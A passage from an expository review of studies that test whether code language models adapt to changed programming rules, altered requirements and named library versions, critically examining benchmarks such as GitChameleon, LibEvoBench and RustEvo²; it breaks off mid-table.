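These figures do not establish the size of the effect. The outcome scores cover only the changed rule, so without matching scores for ordinary Python, the number of errors caused by the rule is unknown. The data also include cases that the rule does not affect. One example printed by Yang and colleagues, a function that checks whether any two numbers in a list are close together, returns the same answer under both rules, so a model that ignored the change would get it right. Such cases would make the scores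 too high as a measure of adaptation. A limit of 2,048 tokens per answer may have lowered the scores, since step-by-step reasoning about a loop can be long. For these reasons, GPT-5's 71.5 and GPT-4's 25% cannot be compared to measure progress. The study does suggest that strong models in 2025 were still prone to errors when tracing a program under an unfamiliar rule.

### A known problem with one requirement changed

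Programmers seldom have to work in a language with new rules, but they often get requests that differ from a familiar one in some detail. *Evaluating Harmful Memorization in LLM Code Generation* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tests this situation using two sets of Python problems, the fairly simple MBPP+ (378 problems) and the harder BigCodeBench. For each problem, GPT-5 changed one element of the reference solution's logic and then wrote a new description to match, with as little rewording as possible.

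One original problem asks for a number in binary, so 8 becomes `1000`. The rewritten problem asks for the binary digits in reverse order, so 8 becomes `0001`. The new description states the reversal, gives this example and changes the function's name. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, a code model from Alibaba, solved the original but failed the rewritten version.

A drop in accuracy on such problems could have many causes. The researchers wanted to isolate cases in which the model goes back to the old solution, so they combined two measurements:

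relative accuracy drop = max(0, 1 − accuracy on rewritten problems / accuracy on original problems)

Harmful Memorization Index = similarity × relative accuracy drop

Similarity measures how closely the model's answers to the rewritten problems match the original solutions. It is the average of edit similarity and structural similarity, and ranges from 0 to 1. For example, Llama 3.1 8B solved 31% of the original BigCodeBench problems. On the rewritten problems, its accuracy was 44% lower in relative terms, and its answers had a similarity of 0.21 to the original solutions. Its index is therefore 0.21 × 0.44, or about 0.09.

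Programs that solve related problems share a lot of code for good reasons, so the index multiplies similarity by the drop in accuracy. If accuracy does not fall, the index is zero however similar the answers are to the old solutions. If accuracy falls but the answers look nothing like the old solutions, the index stays low because the failure is probably a general one.

The index describes a pattern of behaviour and, despite its name, does not show that a model memorised anything. The pattern can also arise when a model has learned a general way to solve such problems and applies it too readily. Zhang and colleagues state that the index cannot establish whether a problem or its solution was in the training data.

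#### The effect of model size

The table gives results for the general-purpose Qwen 2.5 models, with sizes in billions of parameters (weights). The researchers did not calculate an index where a model solved fewer than 10% of the original problems.

| Size | MBPP+, original → rewritten | Index | BigCodeBench, original → rewritten | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 40% → 29% | 0.072 | 9% → 3% | – |
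| 1.5 | 58% → 46% | 0.060 | 23% → 10% | 0.144 |
| 3 | 62% → 56% | 0.019 | 31% → 16% | 0.140 |
| 7 | 69% → 63% | 0.024 | 38% → 20% | 0.130 |
| 14 | 70% → 67% | 0.011 | 39% → 25% | 0.084 |
| 32 | 75% → 77% | 0.000 | 44% → 27% | 0.114 |

On the simpler problems, the effect disappeared in the largest model. On BigCodeBench it shrank, but the 32-billion-parameter model still lost more than a third of its accuracy. The code-specialised Qwen models showed a similar pattern, although their index on MBPP+ was still above zero (0.035) at the largest size.

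This contrasts with the inverse scaling in the name-swapping test, but the two results are compatible because the tests differ in almost every respect. Swapping `len` and `print` contradicts nearly every Python program a model has seen, whereas reversing a string is a common operation that the model only has to notice and add. Larger models may be better at adding familiar operations but no better at using familiar code whose meaning has changed. No study here tested both kinds of change on the same models, so this is a guess.

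On MBPP+, the 14-billion-parameter code model's accuracy fell from 73% to 55% when the rewrite altered a constraint, such as a limit or the step of a loop. Its accuracy rose slightly, from 72% to 76%, when the rewrite reversed the logic, for instance by asking for the smallest value instead of the largest. A changed limit is usually easier to overlook in the description than a reversal, which may explain the difference.

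#### The effect of further training

Zhang and colleagues also trained three models further on part of BigCodeBench and tested them on the rest. They compared *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns to reproduce reference solutions, with *reinforcement learning*, in which it writes its own programs and receives a reward for each. The reward here was 1 if the program passed all its tests and 0 otherwise. For reinforcement learning, they used a common algorithm called proximal policy optimisation.

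The results for Llama 3.1 8B were as follows:

| Training | Accuracy on original problems | Similarity | Relative accuracy drop | Index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.9% | 0.19 | 37% | 0.072 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 27.6% | 0.41 | 44% | 0.182 |
| Reinforcement learning | 26.8% | 0.22 | 36% | 0.080 |

Supervised fine-tuning more than doubled the index, while reinforcement learning left it nearly unchanged. Two Qwen models showed the same contrast. In both, longer fine-tuning raised accuracy on the original problems a little further and also raised the index. This may be because supervised training rewards a model for reproducing the reference solution, while reinforcement learning rewards any program that works.

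The evidence for this is weaker than the index suggests. The test part of BigCodeBench contains 228 problems. The percentages imply that the untrained Llama model solved 59 original problems and 37 rewritten ones, compared with 63 and 35 after supervised fine-tuning and 61 and 39 after reinforcement learning. Differences of two to four problems could easily be due to chance.

The main change was in similarity. If it had stayed at 0.19, the index after fine-tuning would have been about 0.085, not 0.182. The fine-tuned model was trained on BigCodeBench's own reference solutions and probably picked up their style, which would make all its answers, right or wrong, look more like the reference code. The experiment shows that supervised training made the model's code more uniform, but it does not establish that the model became much worse at adapting to a changed requirement.

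### Whether unfamiliar rules are simply harder

People also stumble over changed rules. A programmer who has used Python for years will make indexing mistakes in MATLAB, but we wouldn't conclude that they can't follow instructions. If a new rule simply makes a task harder, habit isn't needed to explain the lower scores.

Wu and colleagues reply that people may do worse under time pressure but can generally work out an unfamiliar task if they have time to reason and correct themselves. They support this hypothesis with research in cognitive science, not with a trial in which people solved the same problems. They also concede that a changed task is sometimes inherently harder and that there may be no objective measure of difficulty.

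Their comprehension checks help less than they seem to. GPT-4 answered 91% of the simple expressions correctly under ThonPy's rule and 99.7% under Python's, but a program with a loop may look up a position many times. If predicting its output took twelve such steps, each with the same added risk of error, GPT-4's score would fall from 74% to about 24%, close to the 25% that the researchers observed. This calculation is rough, because real steps are neither independent nor equally hard, but it shows that a model can understand a rule, have no strong tendency to follow the old one, and still fail most of the time because small errors accumulate.

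Difficulty cannot explain the name-swapping results as easily. A model that finds the choice between two programs too hard should guess and be right about half the time, but GPT-4 was right less than 4% of the time. Scores so far below chance mean that something drew the models towards the wrong program, which in that experiment was always the familiar one. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that models favour familiar code out of habit, although the models tested are old and the task was an artificial choice between two ready-made answers.

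GPT-4's accuracy at addition in different number bases also followed familiarity rather than difficulty. Adding in base 8, where 10 follows 7, is about as hard as adding in base 9, where 10 follows 8, but programmers use base 8 and almost nobody uses base 9. When GPT-4 answered directly, it was correct on 82% of the additions in base 8 and 23% in base 9. It also did better in base 16, which programmers use constantly, than in base 11 (63% against 38%), although base 16 has more digits to learn. With step-by-step reasoning, its score in base 9 rose from 39% without examples to 88% with 16 worked examples in the prompt, so much of the original failure was not a fixed limit on what the model could do.

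Zhang and colleagues checked difficulty more directly by asking four experienced programmers to compare each rewritten problem with its original. The programmers judged 91% of the MBPP+ pairs and 79% of the BigCodeBench pairs to be of similar difficulty, and the rest split almost evenly between harder and easier. As a control, the researchers also reworded the original problems without changing the requirements. Accuracy on BigCodeBench fell by an average of 5% with this rewording, compared with 46% when the requirements changed, so new wording alone was not the main cause of the larger drop.

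This defence is incomplete because the reworded problems kept their original tests, while the rewritten BigCodeBench problems needed new ones. If the new tests were stricter, or checked details that the new descriptions left vague, accuracy would fall for reasons unrelated to habit. The rewritten MBPP+ problems reused the original test inputs, which makes this less likely, and the average drop in accuracy on them was only 12%. BigCodeBench's greater difficulty may explain the difference, but the new tests could account for part of it.

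The similarity scores do not show whether the wrong answers were the old solutions. The two reference solutions differ by only one element, so a correct answer to the new problem also resembles the old solution. In the binary example, the old solution is `bin(n).replace("0b","")`, and adding `[::-1]` to the end reverses the digits and solves the new problem. Both versions would score high on similarity, and so would a failed attempt at the reversal. The researchers also calculated a version of the index that counts similarity only for problems where the model solved the original and failed the rewrite. This connects the two measurements more closely, but it still does not distinguish the old solution from a failed attempt at the new one.

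If a program fails the rewritten problem but passes the original problem's tests, the model has almost certainly solved the original problem again. For ThonPy, a researcher could run each failed program as ordinary Python. The share that pass would suggest how many failures come from habit rather than from botched attempts to follow the new rule.

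## Benchmarks that name a library version

The prompt for ThonPy stated the changed rule and gave examples of it. A version number contains much less information. The line `seaborn==0.13.0` specifies a release of seaborn, a Python library for charts, but not what changed in that release, so the model has to recall the changes from its training. Researchers use the term *version-conditioned generation* for writing code that must work with a named version of a library. This task is more common than swapping `len` and `print`, since many projects fix the versions of their libraries and keep them for years. But a wrong answer is again hard to interpret, because the model may never have learned the specified form.

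### From comparing text to running code

VersiCode, a 2024 benchmark covering 300 libraries, tests whether models can complete code for a named version and migrate code from one version to another. *GitChameleon* (Islah, Gehring and colleagues, 2024) reports that VersiCode has 98,692 problems, drawn from GitHub and Stack Overflow. VersiCode scores answers by comparing their text with a reference answer.

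LibEvolutionEval, also from 2024, sorts APIs by whether they were introduced, modified, deprecated or unchanged. Models fill a gap in a piece of code, and the benchmark scores the names in their answers with F1. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) object that unchanged APIs dominate the test and that F1 treats a call from the wrong version like any other wrong name.

Islah and colleagues instead ran the models' code with the named library version installed. They wrote 116 problems from the changelogs of 11 libraries, each with a test. GPT-4o solved 39.9% of the problems at least once in ten attempts, and 43.7% when it was given the error from a failed program. Among models without instruction training, larger ones usually did better (a rank correlation of 0.82), whereas several families in the name-swapping test got worse with size. The difference may arise because this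 benchmark mainly tests knowledge of libraries, which larger models tend to retain in more detail.

Running the code catches a version error only if the error makes the test fail. One problem, based on NumPy 1.25.0, asks for a function that checks whether every element of an array is true. The changelog for that release recommends replacing `np.alltrue` with `np.all`. The published test runs the function on `[1, 1, 1, 1]` and compares the answer with that of `np.all`. The old call would pass, because the release deprecates `np.alltrue` without removing it. A function that always returns `True` would also pass. Because `np.all` exists in older versions of NumPy too, a model could write the recommended call without using the version number.

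### The violin plot in seaborn 0.13.0

Misra, Islah and colleagues (2026), in *GitChameleon 2.0*, expanded the benchmark to 328 problems from 26 libraries. One of them asks for a violin plot, a chart that shows how values are spread as a smooth outline. The function must take its data from a table, scale the bandwidth (which controls the smoothness) to 1.5, and work with seaborn 0.13.0. GPT-4o-mini wrote

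`sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw=1.5)`

The test rejected this with a message that `bw` should not be used and that `bw_method` and `bw_adjust` replace it. The first of these determines how seaborn calculates the bandwidth and the second scales the result, so the request probably calls for

`sns.violinplot(x='x', y='y', data=data, bw_adjust=1.5)`

The failure was an `AssertionError` raised by the test itself. If seaborn had rejected the old parameter, Python would normally have raised a `TypeError`. The old call therefore probably still drew a chart, and a programmer without this test might not have noticed the problem. In this respect the test is much better than the one for `np.alltrue`.

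Why the model wrote the familiar form is not clear from the answer. The prompt does not mention `bw_adjust`. The benchmark's newest library versions date from 2023, and a model released in 2024 may have seen little code that uses them.

### Scores on GitChameleon 2.0

The main score is the share of problems for which the model's code passes hidden tests. The table shows results for a first attempt, a program repaired after error feedback, and a prompt with three retrieved documents. Most of these results have a standard error of nearly three percentage points.

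| Model | First attempt | After error feedback | With retrieved documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 55.2% | – | – |
| o1 | 51.2% | 57.6% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50.0% | 61.3% | 56.7% |
| GPT-4o | 49.1% | 64.9% | 52.1% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48.8% | 65.9% | 56.1% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.5% | 63.4% | 58.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 44.2% | 68.0% | 48.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 43.6% | – | – |
| GPT-4.5 | 40.8% | 66.2% | – |
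| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 38.1% | 65.9% | 55.2% |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 33.8% | 67.7% | 37.8% |

The abstract's figure of 48% to 51% is for the larger commercial models from 2024 and early 2025, whose scores are too close together to rank. Misra and colleagues later added Gemini 3 Flash, which did somewhat better.

Asking the models to reason step by step had mixed effects. It raised o3-mini's score from 44.5% to 50.9% but lowered o1's from 51.2% to 41.2% and GPT-4.1-nano's from 33.8% to 11.9%. Library knowledge alone is unlikely to explain a drop as large as GPT-4.1-nano's. The model may also have had trouble with the required answer format, which included a list of steps as well as the code.

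#### Types of change and release years

Models did best when a function had kept its name but changed its behaviour. They solved about 55% to 65% of these problems on the first attempt, compared with 25% to 50% of those that involved a newly added feature.

Cautious code may explain part of the difference. One problem requires code that uses SciPy 1.11.1 to check whether every matrix in a batch is invertible. The reference solution gives the whole batch to SciPy's `det` function. Gemini 2.5 Pro passed by calling `det` on one matrix at a time, which does not depend on how a particular version handles batches. Its answer therefore doesn't show whether the model had learned about the change.

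A new feature is harder to work around, because the right code depends on whether a function exists yet. Another problem asks for the logarithm of the cumulative normal distribution (the probability that a normally distributed number falls below a given value). PyTorch 1.9.0 has no suitable function, so the reference solution uses SciPy. Claude 3.7 Sonnet calculated the probability in PyTorch and then took its logarithm. For an input of −40 the correct result is about −804.6, but the probability is too small for the computer to store, so it becomes zero and its logarithm becomes minus infinity. Gemini 2.5 Pro called `log_cdf`, which PyTorch's normal distribution does not have. Misra and colleagues suspect that it confused PyTorch with another library. Neither model fell back on an older PyTorch call, and Claude's mistake was in its numerical method.

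For most systems, scores differed little between library versions released in 2021, 2022 and 2023. The benchmark contains too few earlier versions to show a longer trend.

#### Failures with other causes

Misra and colleagues chose versions that most of the models had probably seen in training, to test whether a model that knows several versions can write code for the right one. But in an appendix they describe the benchmark as a test of whether models retain knowledge about versions, and they acknowledge that they did not separate version errors from faulty logic. They argue that logic matters little because most reference solutions contain fewer than five logical steps. However, Claude failed the normal-distribution problem for a numerical reason, even though the reference solution contains only three steps.

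The *API hit rate*, the share of answers that call every API in the reference solution, gives a rough idea of how many failures have other causes. GPT-4.5's hit rate was 52.8%, but only 40.8% of its answers passed, so at least 12% called the right APIs and still failed. Some of these may have had an outdated argument like `bw`, and others may have had a fault unrelated to versions.

The models also tended to fail on the same problems. On first attempts, any two of the 11 models both passed or both failed on roughly 70% to 84% of the problems. If two models each solved half of the problems and their results were independent, they would agree on about half. Shared gaps in public training data could produce this pattern, but so could faulty tests. An AI coding agent built on GPT-4.1 wrote the hidden tests, and the researchers corrected them by hand where necessary.

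### Error messages, documents and agents

Error feedback helped every model in the table that received it. When a program failed, the researchers gave the model its earlier explanation and the error from a short visible test, then asked for a corrected program. GPT-4.1-nano doubled its score and scored higher than GPT-4.1.

In one case, GPT-4.5 had to calculate the exponential of each matrix in a batch with SciPy 1.8.1. It passed the whole batch to `linalg.expm`, which in that version accepts only a single matrix. The model received an error message that the input was not a square matrix, and it rewrote the code to process the matrices one by one. The message did not include a solution, so the model must already have been able to write code that works with the older version.

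The message in the seaborn problem, by contrast, names the new parameters. A model that repairs its code after reading the message has followed an instruction and may not have known the parameters beforehand. The improvement therefore reflects both knowledge that the models failed to use at first and information that the tests gave them. The published repair prompt also has a separate field for the library version, which the first-attempt template lacks. Misra and colleagues state that every prompt included the version, but the separate field may have made it more prominent.

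Some of the improvement was limited to the visible tests. After feedback, GPT-4.1's pass rate rose from 49.1% to 76.8% on those tests and from 48.5% to 63.4% on the hidden ones. Programmers would also rarely have tests like the visible ones, since somebody who knew about the library change had to write them.

Retrieved documents helped less than error messages. The search system chose three documents for each problem from a collection of 536, and the best score with them was 59.4%, from Claude 4 Sonnet. Judging by the reported recall, the search found only about half of the relevant documents, but the reported precision implies that it found about three quarters. Either way, some prompts lacked the page the model needed, so the remaining failures are not evidence that models ignored the documentation.

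The researchers also built agents that could search the web, and gave some of them a *sandbox*, a separate environment for running code with the right library versions. With one search tool, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 41.7% without the sandbox and 55.3% with it. The benefit was less consistent than the paper's summary suggests. With another search tool, Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 46.5% without the sandbox and 44.4% with it, though that difference could be due to chance.

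Adding search could even lower the score. GPT-4o solved 49.1% of the problems without tools, but only 24% to 34% as an agent that could search but not run code. With the sandbox for running code, the agent solved 33% to 50%. A lack of library knowledge cannot explain why the model did worse with more information, so perhaps it handled the agent's longer procedure badly.

Commercial coding assistants, all with access to the internet and a terminal, did little better than the models they used did on their own. Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 48.8%, the same as the model alone. The assistants Goose and Cline scored 55.5% and 54.6% with GPT-4.1, compared with 48.5% for the model alone.

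One published transcript shows how search can fail. Zencoder, another coding assistant, had to calculate a Bessel function (a standard function in physics) with PyTorch 1.10, which provides it as `torch.special.i0`. The assistant thought of the right function and searched the web three times to check whether that version had it. Because it found no clear answer, it wrote its own approximation. For an input of 20, the result was about 0.6% too low, far outside the test's tolerance.

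### The same libraries across 29 versions

Writing problems by hand takes a long time (Misra and colleagues spent about 350 hours on theirs), so Cipollone and colleagues automated it. They compared the official documentation with the installed packages to record which functions and parameters exist in 29 versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. They call an API *stable* if it is identical in all the versions covered and *evolving* if the maintainers added, removed or changed it.

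Their benchmark has about 124,000 prompts in three tasks. In the first, models fill in a missing call in code from public projects that specify a library version. In the second, they name a function from a description that leaves out its name. In the third, *signature recall*, they list all of a function's parameters, given its name and a library version. The researchers tested 13 models without tools and, in the main experiment, without step-by-step reasoning. They did not run the code.

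The following scores are averages across the tasks and libraries:

| Model | Stable APIs | Evolving APIs | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 92.0 | 86.4 | 5.6 |
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3 | 86.1 | 6.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3 | 82.4 | 6.9 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 87.8 | 78.5 | 9.3 |
| GPT-5.1 | 83.8 | 71.6 | 12.2 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 80.2 | 68.9 | 11.3 |

Every model tested did worse on evolving APIs, including GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026. The results do not cover later flagship models.

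The size of the difference depends on the task. Given the surrounding code and a description of the function, GPT-5.5 filled in 90.4% of stable and 89.0% of evolving PyTorch calls correctly, a gap within the margin of error. On signature recall, it scored 95.7 for stable PyTorch functions and 86.1 for evolving ones, and the gap reached 99.0 to 80.1 for SciPy. Programmers mostly need a model to write calls, and the best model had little trouble doing that with changing APIs.

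#### Newer releases and rarer code

Scores for stable APIs hardly varied from the oldest release to the newest, while scores for evolving APIs fell. Cipollone and colleagues tested whether this was because models know less about releases close to their knowledge cutoffs. They used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose cutoffs are all later than the newest library version in the benchmark, and the gap between stable and evolving APIs still widened towards the newer releases. For models with earlier cutoffs, scores on evolving APIs fell by 4.8 points before the cutoff and by another 8.3 after it.

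The researchers attribute the decline to how much code existed for each version when the models were trained. Wang, Wu and colleagues gave the same explanation for the age of the versions that models choose, and it seems plausible here too. If it is right, models can score lower on new functions just because little code used them at training time, even if the models don't confuse versions. Comparing stable and evolving APIs cannot separate rarity from confusion, because stable APIs also have the longest continuous history.

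#### Confusion between versions

Cipollone and colleagues measure confusion more directly by sorting wrong answers into categories. An *anachronistic* answer uses a function or parameter that exists in another version of the library but not in the one named. An *unknown* answer uses something that isn't in any of the recorded versions.

In the signature recall task, about 4% to 14% of the parameters that models listed were anachronistic, depending on the model and library. Unknown parameters were more common than anachronistic ones for nearly every model and library. For GPT-5.5 on PyTorch, 6.3% were anachronistic and 6.5% were unknown. When it filled in the parameters of a call in real code, only 1.5% were anachronistic, perhaps because a call usually needs only a few parameters. These numbers do not support the paper's conclusion that version confusion causes more of the failures than invention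 does, and the paper's appendix calls version confusion a secondary problem.

The benchmark's combined score, the Software Evolution Understanding Score, reflects this. In simplified form it is

score = 2SE / (S + E) − ½ × variation in E − ½ × anachronistic rate

where S and E are the scores on stable and evolving APIs. The variation is the standard deviation of E across versions. For GPT-5.4 the first term is about 89.1, and the two deductions are 2.0 and 1.0. The result, 86.1, is close to the published 86.0, which averages the separate scores for each library and task. Anachronistic answers cost the 13 models between 0.9 and 1.8 points, so the ranking mostly reflects general knowledge of the libraries.

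### What the version label adds

Cipollone and colleagues also tested the effect of the label itself. In the first task, they began with the surrounding code alone, then added a description of the function, and finally a comment with the required version. The description raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. The version added almost nothing:

| GPT-5.5, evolving APIs | Code and description | With version |
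|---|---|---|
| PyTorch | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| NumPy | 83.6% | 84.5% |
| SciPy | 90.1% | 89.8% |

These differences are too small to distinguish from chance. The "documentation" that helped was a short description of what the function does, without its name or signature. The models could use it to identify the function the programmer wanted, but not to learn how that function had changed.

The researchers conclude that current models largely fail to account for library versions. This comparison is weak evidence for that because it scores only the function's name. Many of the evolving APIs changed their parameters but kept their names, so the version cannot affect the correct answer for them. There were also few errors for the label to correct. With the label in the prompt, at most 1.1% of GPT-5.5's answers in any of the three libraries were functions missing from the named version, and accuracy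 was nearly the same without the label.

Cipollone and colleagues reply that the low rate hides a lack of knowledge, because models that are unsure choose common functions that exist in most versions. That may be true, but a model that doesn't know the right function would not learn it from a version number. The version number should matter most for parameters, but every prompt that asks about parameters includes it, so the experiment has no prompts without it for comparison.

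Naming the version had a slightly larger effect when models reasoned step by step. On evolving PyTorch APIs, it raised accuracy by 2.5 points for GPT-5.1, 2.8 for Gemini 3 Flash and 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4.6, compared with changes of 1.2, 1.6 and −0.1 without reasoning. Reasoning also raised scores overall, but the gap between stable and evolving APIs still widened towards newer releases, from 5.2 points in the oldest to 21.7 in the newest for GPT-5.1.

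The researchers then gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web-search tool and repeated the 16,444 PyTorch prompts from the first task. The model never used the tool. This is consistent with their argument that a model does not look for documentation unless it detects a gap in its knowledge. The prompt may also have contributed, because it instructed the model to output only the missing code.

### Testing the same task under two versions

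To measure whether a model responds to the version label, a benchmark can give it the same task twice with different versions. For example, one prompt might ask for a least-squares solution in PyTorch 1.8 and another for the same thing in PyTorch 2.6.0. The first requires `torch.lstsq(B, A)` and the second `torch.linalg.lstsq(A, B)`, because each version supports only one of the two functions.

Assume that a model always writes one of these two calls correctly but ignores the version. Let p be the chance that it writes the old call. Since the label has no effect, p is the same for both prompts. The model is right with probability p on the first and 1 − p on the second, so its average score is

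[p + (1 − p)] / 2 = 50%

A model that ignores the version label averages 50%, whether it always writes the old call, always writes the new one, or picks at random. If it writes one of the two calls correctly in only a share c of its answers, it averages c / 2, which is 40% when c is 80%.

Counting the pairs in which both answers are right separates the models better. A model that ignores the label and always gives the same answer gets no pairs right. If it instead chooses between the two calls at random, writing one of them with probability p, it gets a pair right with probability p(1 − p), which is at most 25%. A model that knows both calls and follows the label gets nearly all pairs right.

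The average can also hide a response to the label. Suppose each label shifts the odds tenfold towards the right call in the earlier made-up model, which favours the old call by 50 to 1. The model then writes the new call in 17% of its answers for PyTorch 2.6.0 and 0.2% of those for PyTorch 1.8, but its average score is 58%, not far above that of a model that ignores the label. Researchers should therefore measure how often the model writes each form under each label, as well as how often it is right.

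GitChameleon 2.0's scores of 48% to 51% do not mean that the models ignored the version, because the benchmark as a whole does not consist of pairs and many wrong answers use neither the old form nor the new one. Misra and colleagues mention that some of their problems have the same or a similar description and differ in version, but they do not report a separate score for these.

Signature recall in LibEvoBench is closer to a paired test, because it tests the same function in several versions. But its scoring can penalize a model very little for ignoring the version label. If a function has ten parameters and the maintainers rename one, a model that always lists the old parameters gets a perfect score for the old version and an F1 of 0.9 for the new one, because nine of the ten are still right. It averages 0.95 without using the label. The published averages do not show how often a model's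 answer changes in the right direction between versions, but Cipollone and colleagues could check this for each changed function using their existing data.

Even a properly paired test cannot fully distinguish a model that never learned `torch.linalg.lstsq` from one that learned it but always writes the old call. Unless the prompts also supply the new interface, the two models would give the same answers to both prompts.

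## When the prompt or further training supplies the new interface

Researchers have supplied the new interface through documentation in the prompt and through further training. The errors that remain help show whether a model lacked knowledge of the new interface or had it and wrote the familiar one anyway. But many answers fit neither explanation, and the studies differ in how carefully they record what the model wrote in place of the new interface.

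### From a short description to full documentation

Ashik and colleagues collected 270 changes from the release notes of Python libraries such as NumPy, SciPy and PyTorch. Of these, 45 deprecated or removed a function for which the maintainers recommended a replacement, 128 changed a function's name, parameters or return value, and 97 added a new function. The researchers tested GPT-4o mini and ten open models with 1.3 to 34 billion parameters. As far as the cutoffs are known, the models' training ended before these changes were released.

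Each prompt asked for a short program that demonstrates the function. One version described only the change, for example that SciPy has removed `scipy.histogram` and programs should call `numpy.histogram` directly. The other added the full documentation, including the function's signature and usage notes.

The executable rate counts only the answers that adopted the change, even incorrectly, so multiplying it by the adoption rate gives an estimate of how many of all the answers both used the change and ran:

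| | Description only | With documentation |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption rate | 74.64% | 92.87% |
| Executable rate | 42.55% | 66.36% |
| Product of the two | 32% | 62% |

Multiplying two averages gives only an approximate result, and these averages give the 45 deprecated functions as much weight as the 128 modified ones. Counting individual programs instead gives success rates of 34% without documentation and 58% with it. Documentation removed a large share of the failures, which is good evidence that missing information had caused those failures, but about two in five answers still failed.

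CodeLlama-13B adopted the replacement for a deprecated function in only 7 of 45 cases with the description alone, and in 40 with the documentation. The description already recommended a replacement, and the researchers note that the models' training data probably included many of the replacements. For those functions, the documentation may have helped more by making the new name prominent in the prompt than by teaching the model something new. That would fit overriding, but the researchers did not classify the failures in this condition, so it is unclear whether CodeLlama-13B wrote the old function or something else.

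They also never ran the prompts without any information about the change, so the models' default forms are unknown. Bae and colleagues, by contrast, record the default first.

### How often the old call came back

The researchers classified the failures that remained under their best prompting, which supplied the documentation and also asked the models to reason first and check their code afterwards. The published percentages use different denominators, so it helps to convert them into counts out of all 2,970 answers:

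| Outcome | Answers | Share of all answers |
|---|---|---|
| Used the change and ran | 1,994 | 67% |
| Used the change, but misused the API and failed | about 407 | 14% |
| Used the change, but failed for an unrelated reason | about 374 | 13% |
| Did not use the change | 195 | 7% |

Of the 195 answers in the last row, 42.1% (82) ignored the change, 16.4% (32) used only the old API, and 12.3% (24) mixed old and new. Most of the others invented a function or fitted none of the categories. The 32 that used only the old API are about 1% of all the answers.

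This figure is probably too low, because some answers in other categories also fell back on familiar code. In one case, the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to demonstrate `numpy.unique_values`, a function introduced in NumPy 2.0.0, and supplied its documentation. The model wrote

`unique_values = np.unique(array)`

It used the new function's name for a variable and called an older function that does a similar job. The researchers count this as ignoring the change. If all 82 such answers and all 24 mixed ones reverted to familiar code, the total would be 138, or just under 5%.

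Wrong parameters caused another 26.6% of the 781 execution failures, about 208 programs. Adding all of them would raise the total to about 12%, which is certainly too high because at least one of these errors has nothing to do with an older interface. In that program, GPT-4o mini called SciPy's new `cubature` function correctly except for the option `rule='genz-malek'`, apparently a misspelling of `genz-malik`.

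These counts are all rough because GPT-5 mini judged whether each answer used the change, and it agreed with human labels on 91.4% of a sample of 1,000. Its error rate of nearly 9% is larger than the 7% of answers in the last row of the table. Ashik and colleagues conclude that models struggle to override outdated knowledge. Their counts show this happening, but under the best prompting it explains only a minority of the failures. Misuse of the new function and ordinary programming errors were both more common.

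### Why modified functions were the hardest

The next table gives the share of all answers that used the change and ran, calculated from the published counts:

| Type of change | Description only | With documentation | With reasoning and self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deprecated function | 31% | 73% | 78% |
| Modified function | 35% | 50% | 59% |
| New function | 33% | 61% | 73% |

Models did better with replacements for deprecated functions than with new functions, which have no direct predecessor. If an older function's familiarity were the main obstacle, they should have done worse with the replacements. They probably did better because many of the replacements were already familiar, so the models only had to switch from one known function to another.

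A modified function usually keeps its name and changes only a parameter, so a model that writes the name it knows will tend to continue with the arguments it knows. Ashik and colleagues suggest that such small changes conflict most strongly with what a model has learned. Of the 195 answers that did not use the change, 173 involved modified functions. In 43.4% of those 173, the model called the right function but ignored the new parameter.

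The task may have added to this number. When asked to demonstrate a function that has gained an optional parameter, a model can write a valid program that leaves the parameter out, which still counts as a failure to adopt the change.

Documentation lowered the executable rate in two of the 33 combinations of model and type of change, both involving modified functions. GPT-4o mini went from 94 of 121 adopting programs (78%) to 87 of 124 (70%), which could be chance. CodeLlama-13B fell from 44 of 105 (42%) to 17 of 119 (14%), which chance does not explain. The 7- and 34-billion-parameter versions of CodeLlama both improved, and CodeLlama-13B reached 64% when it also checked its code, so it could use these functions. The researchers do not explain the drop.

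That CodeLlama-13B result also distorts the comparison between modified and new functions. Without that model, the average executable rate with documentation is about 63% for both. The remaining difference is in adoption, which averaged 87% for modified functions and 97% for new ones.

The self-check gave the models no new facts about the library, so its results provide some evidence about what caused the errors. For deprecated functions, answers that failed to use the replacement fell from 26 of 495 with documentation to 13 with reasoning, and to 3 when the models also checked their code. The models could evidently write the replacement in most of these cases but had not done so at first, which fits habit better than ignorance. However, the check explicitly told them that the old function must not appear, and that reminder could itself outweigh a habit. For modified and new functions, the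 check mainly increased the number of programs that ran, so it mostly corrected faulty code.

#### Examples and signatures

In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at what information a model needs. For each model, they kept only tasks that it failed three times without help and that a stronger model solved with the full information, so the information was sufficient for at least the stronger model. In their main test, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B attempted 1,670 such tasks, which covered 856 new or changed functions.

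The model solved 43.0% of the tasks when given the function's name and parameters, 67.2% when given usage examples, and 71.4% when given everything, including the function's source code. For functions whose signature had changed, it solved 61.2% with examples alone and 71.4% with the signature added. For new functions, adding the signature raised the rate only from 68.5% to 69.1%.

When the prompt included both examples and the signature, changed functions were no harder than new ones. An example shows only the parameters it uses, and the model may fill in the others from the old signature it learned. If so, the old signature mattered mostly when the prompt left something out. But even with enough information, this small model failed more than a quarter of the tasks.

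### Rust functions before and after the cutoff

Models are best at Python. *RustEvo²* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) ran a similar test in Rust, which releases a new version about every six weeks. It turned 588 API changes, 380 of them in Rust's official libraries, into programming tasks with tests. The task descriptions do not name the required function, but the prompts in the main experiment included information about it. The tests check that the program uses the function and behaves correctly.

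The best of the ten models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, solved 65.3% of the tasks. The averages for all ten depended on the type of change:

| Type of change | Tasks | Average pass@1 |
|---|---|---|
| Function newly declared stable | 184 | 65.8% |
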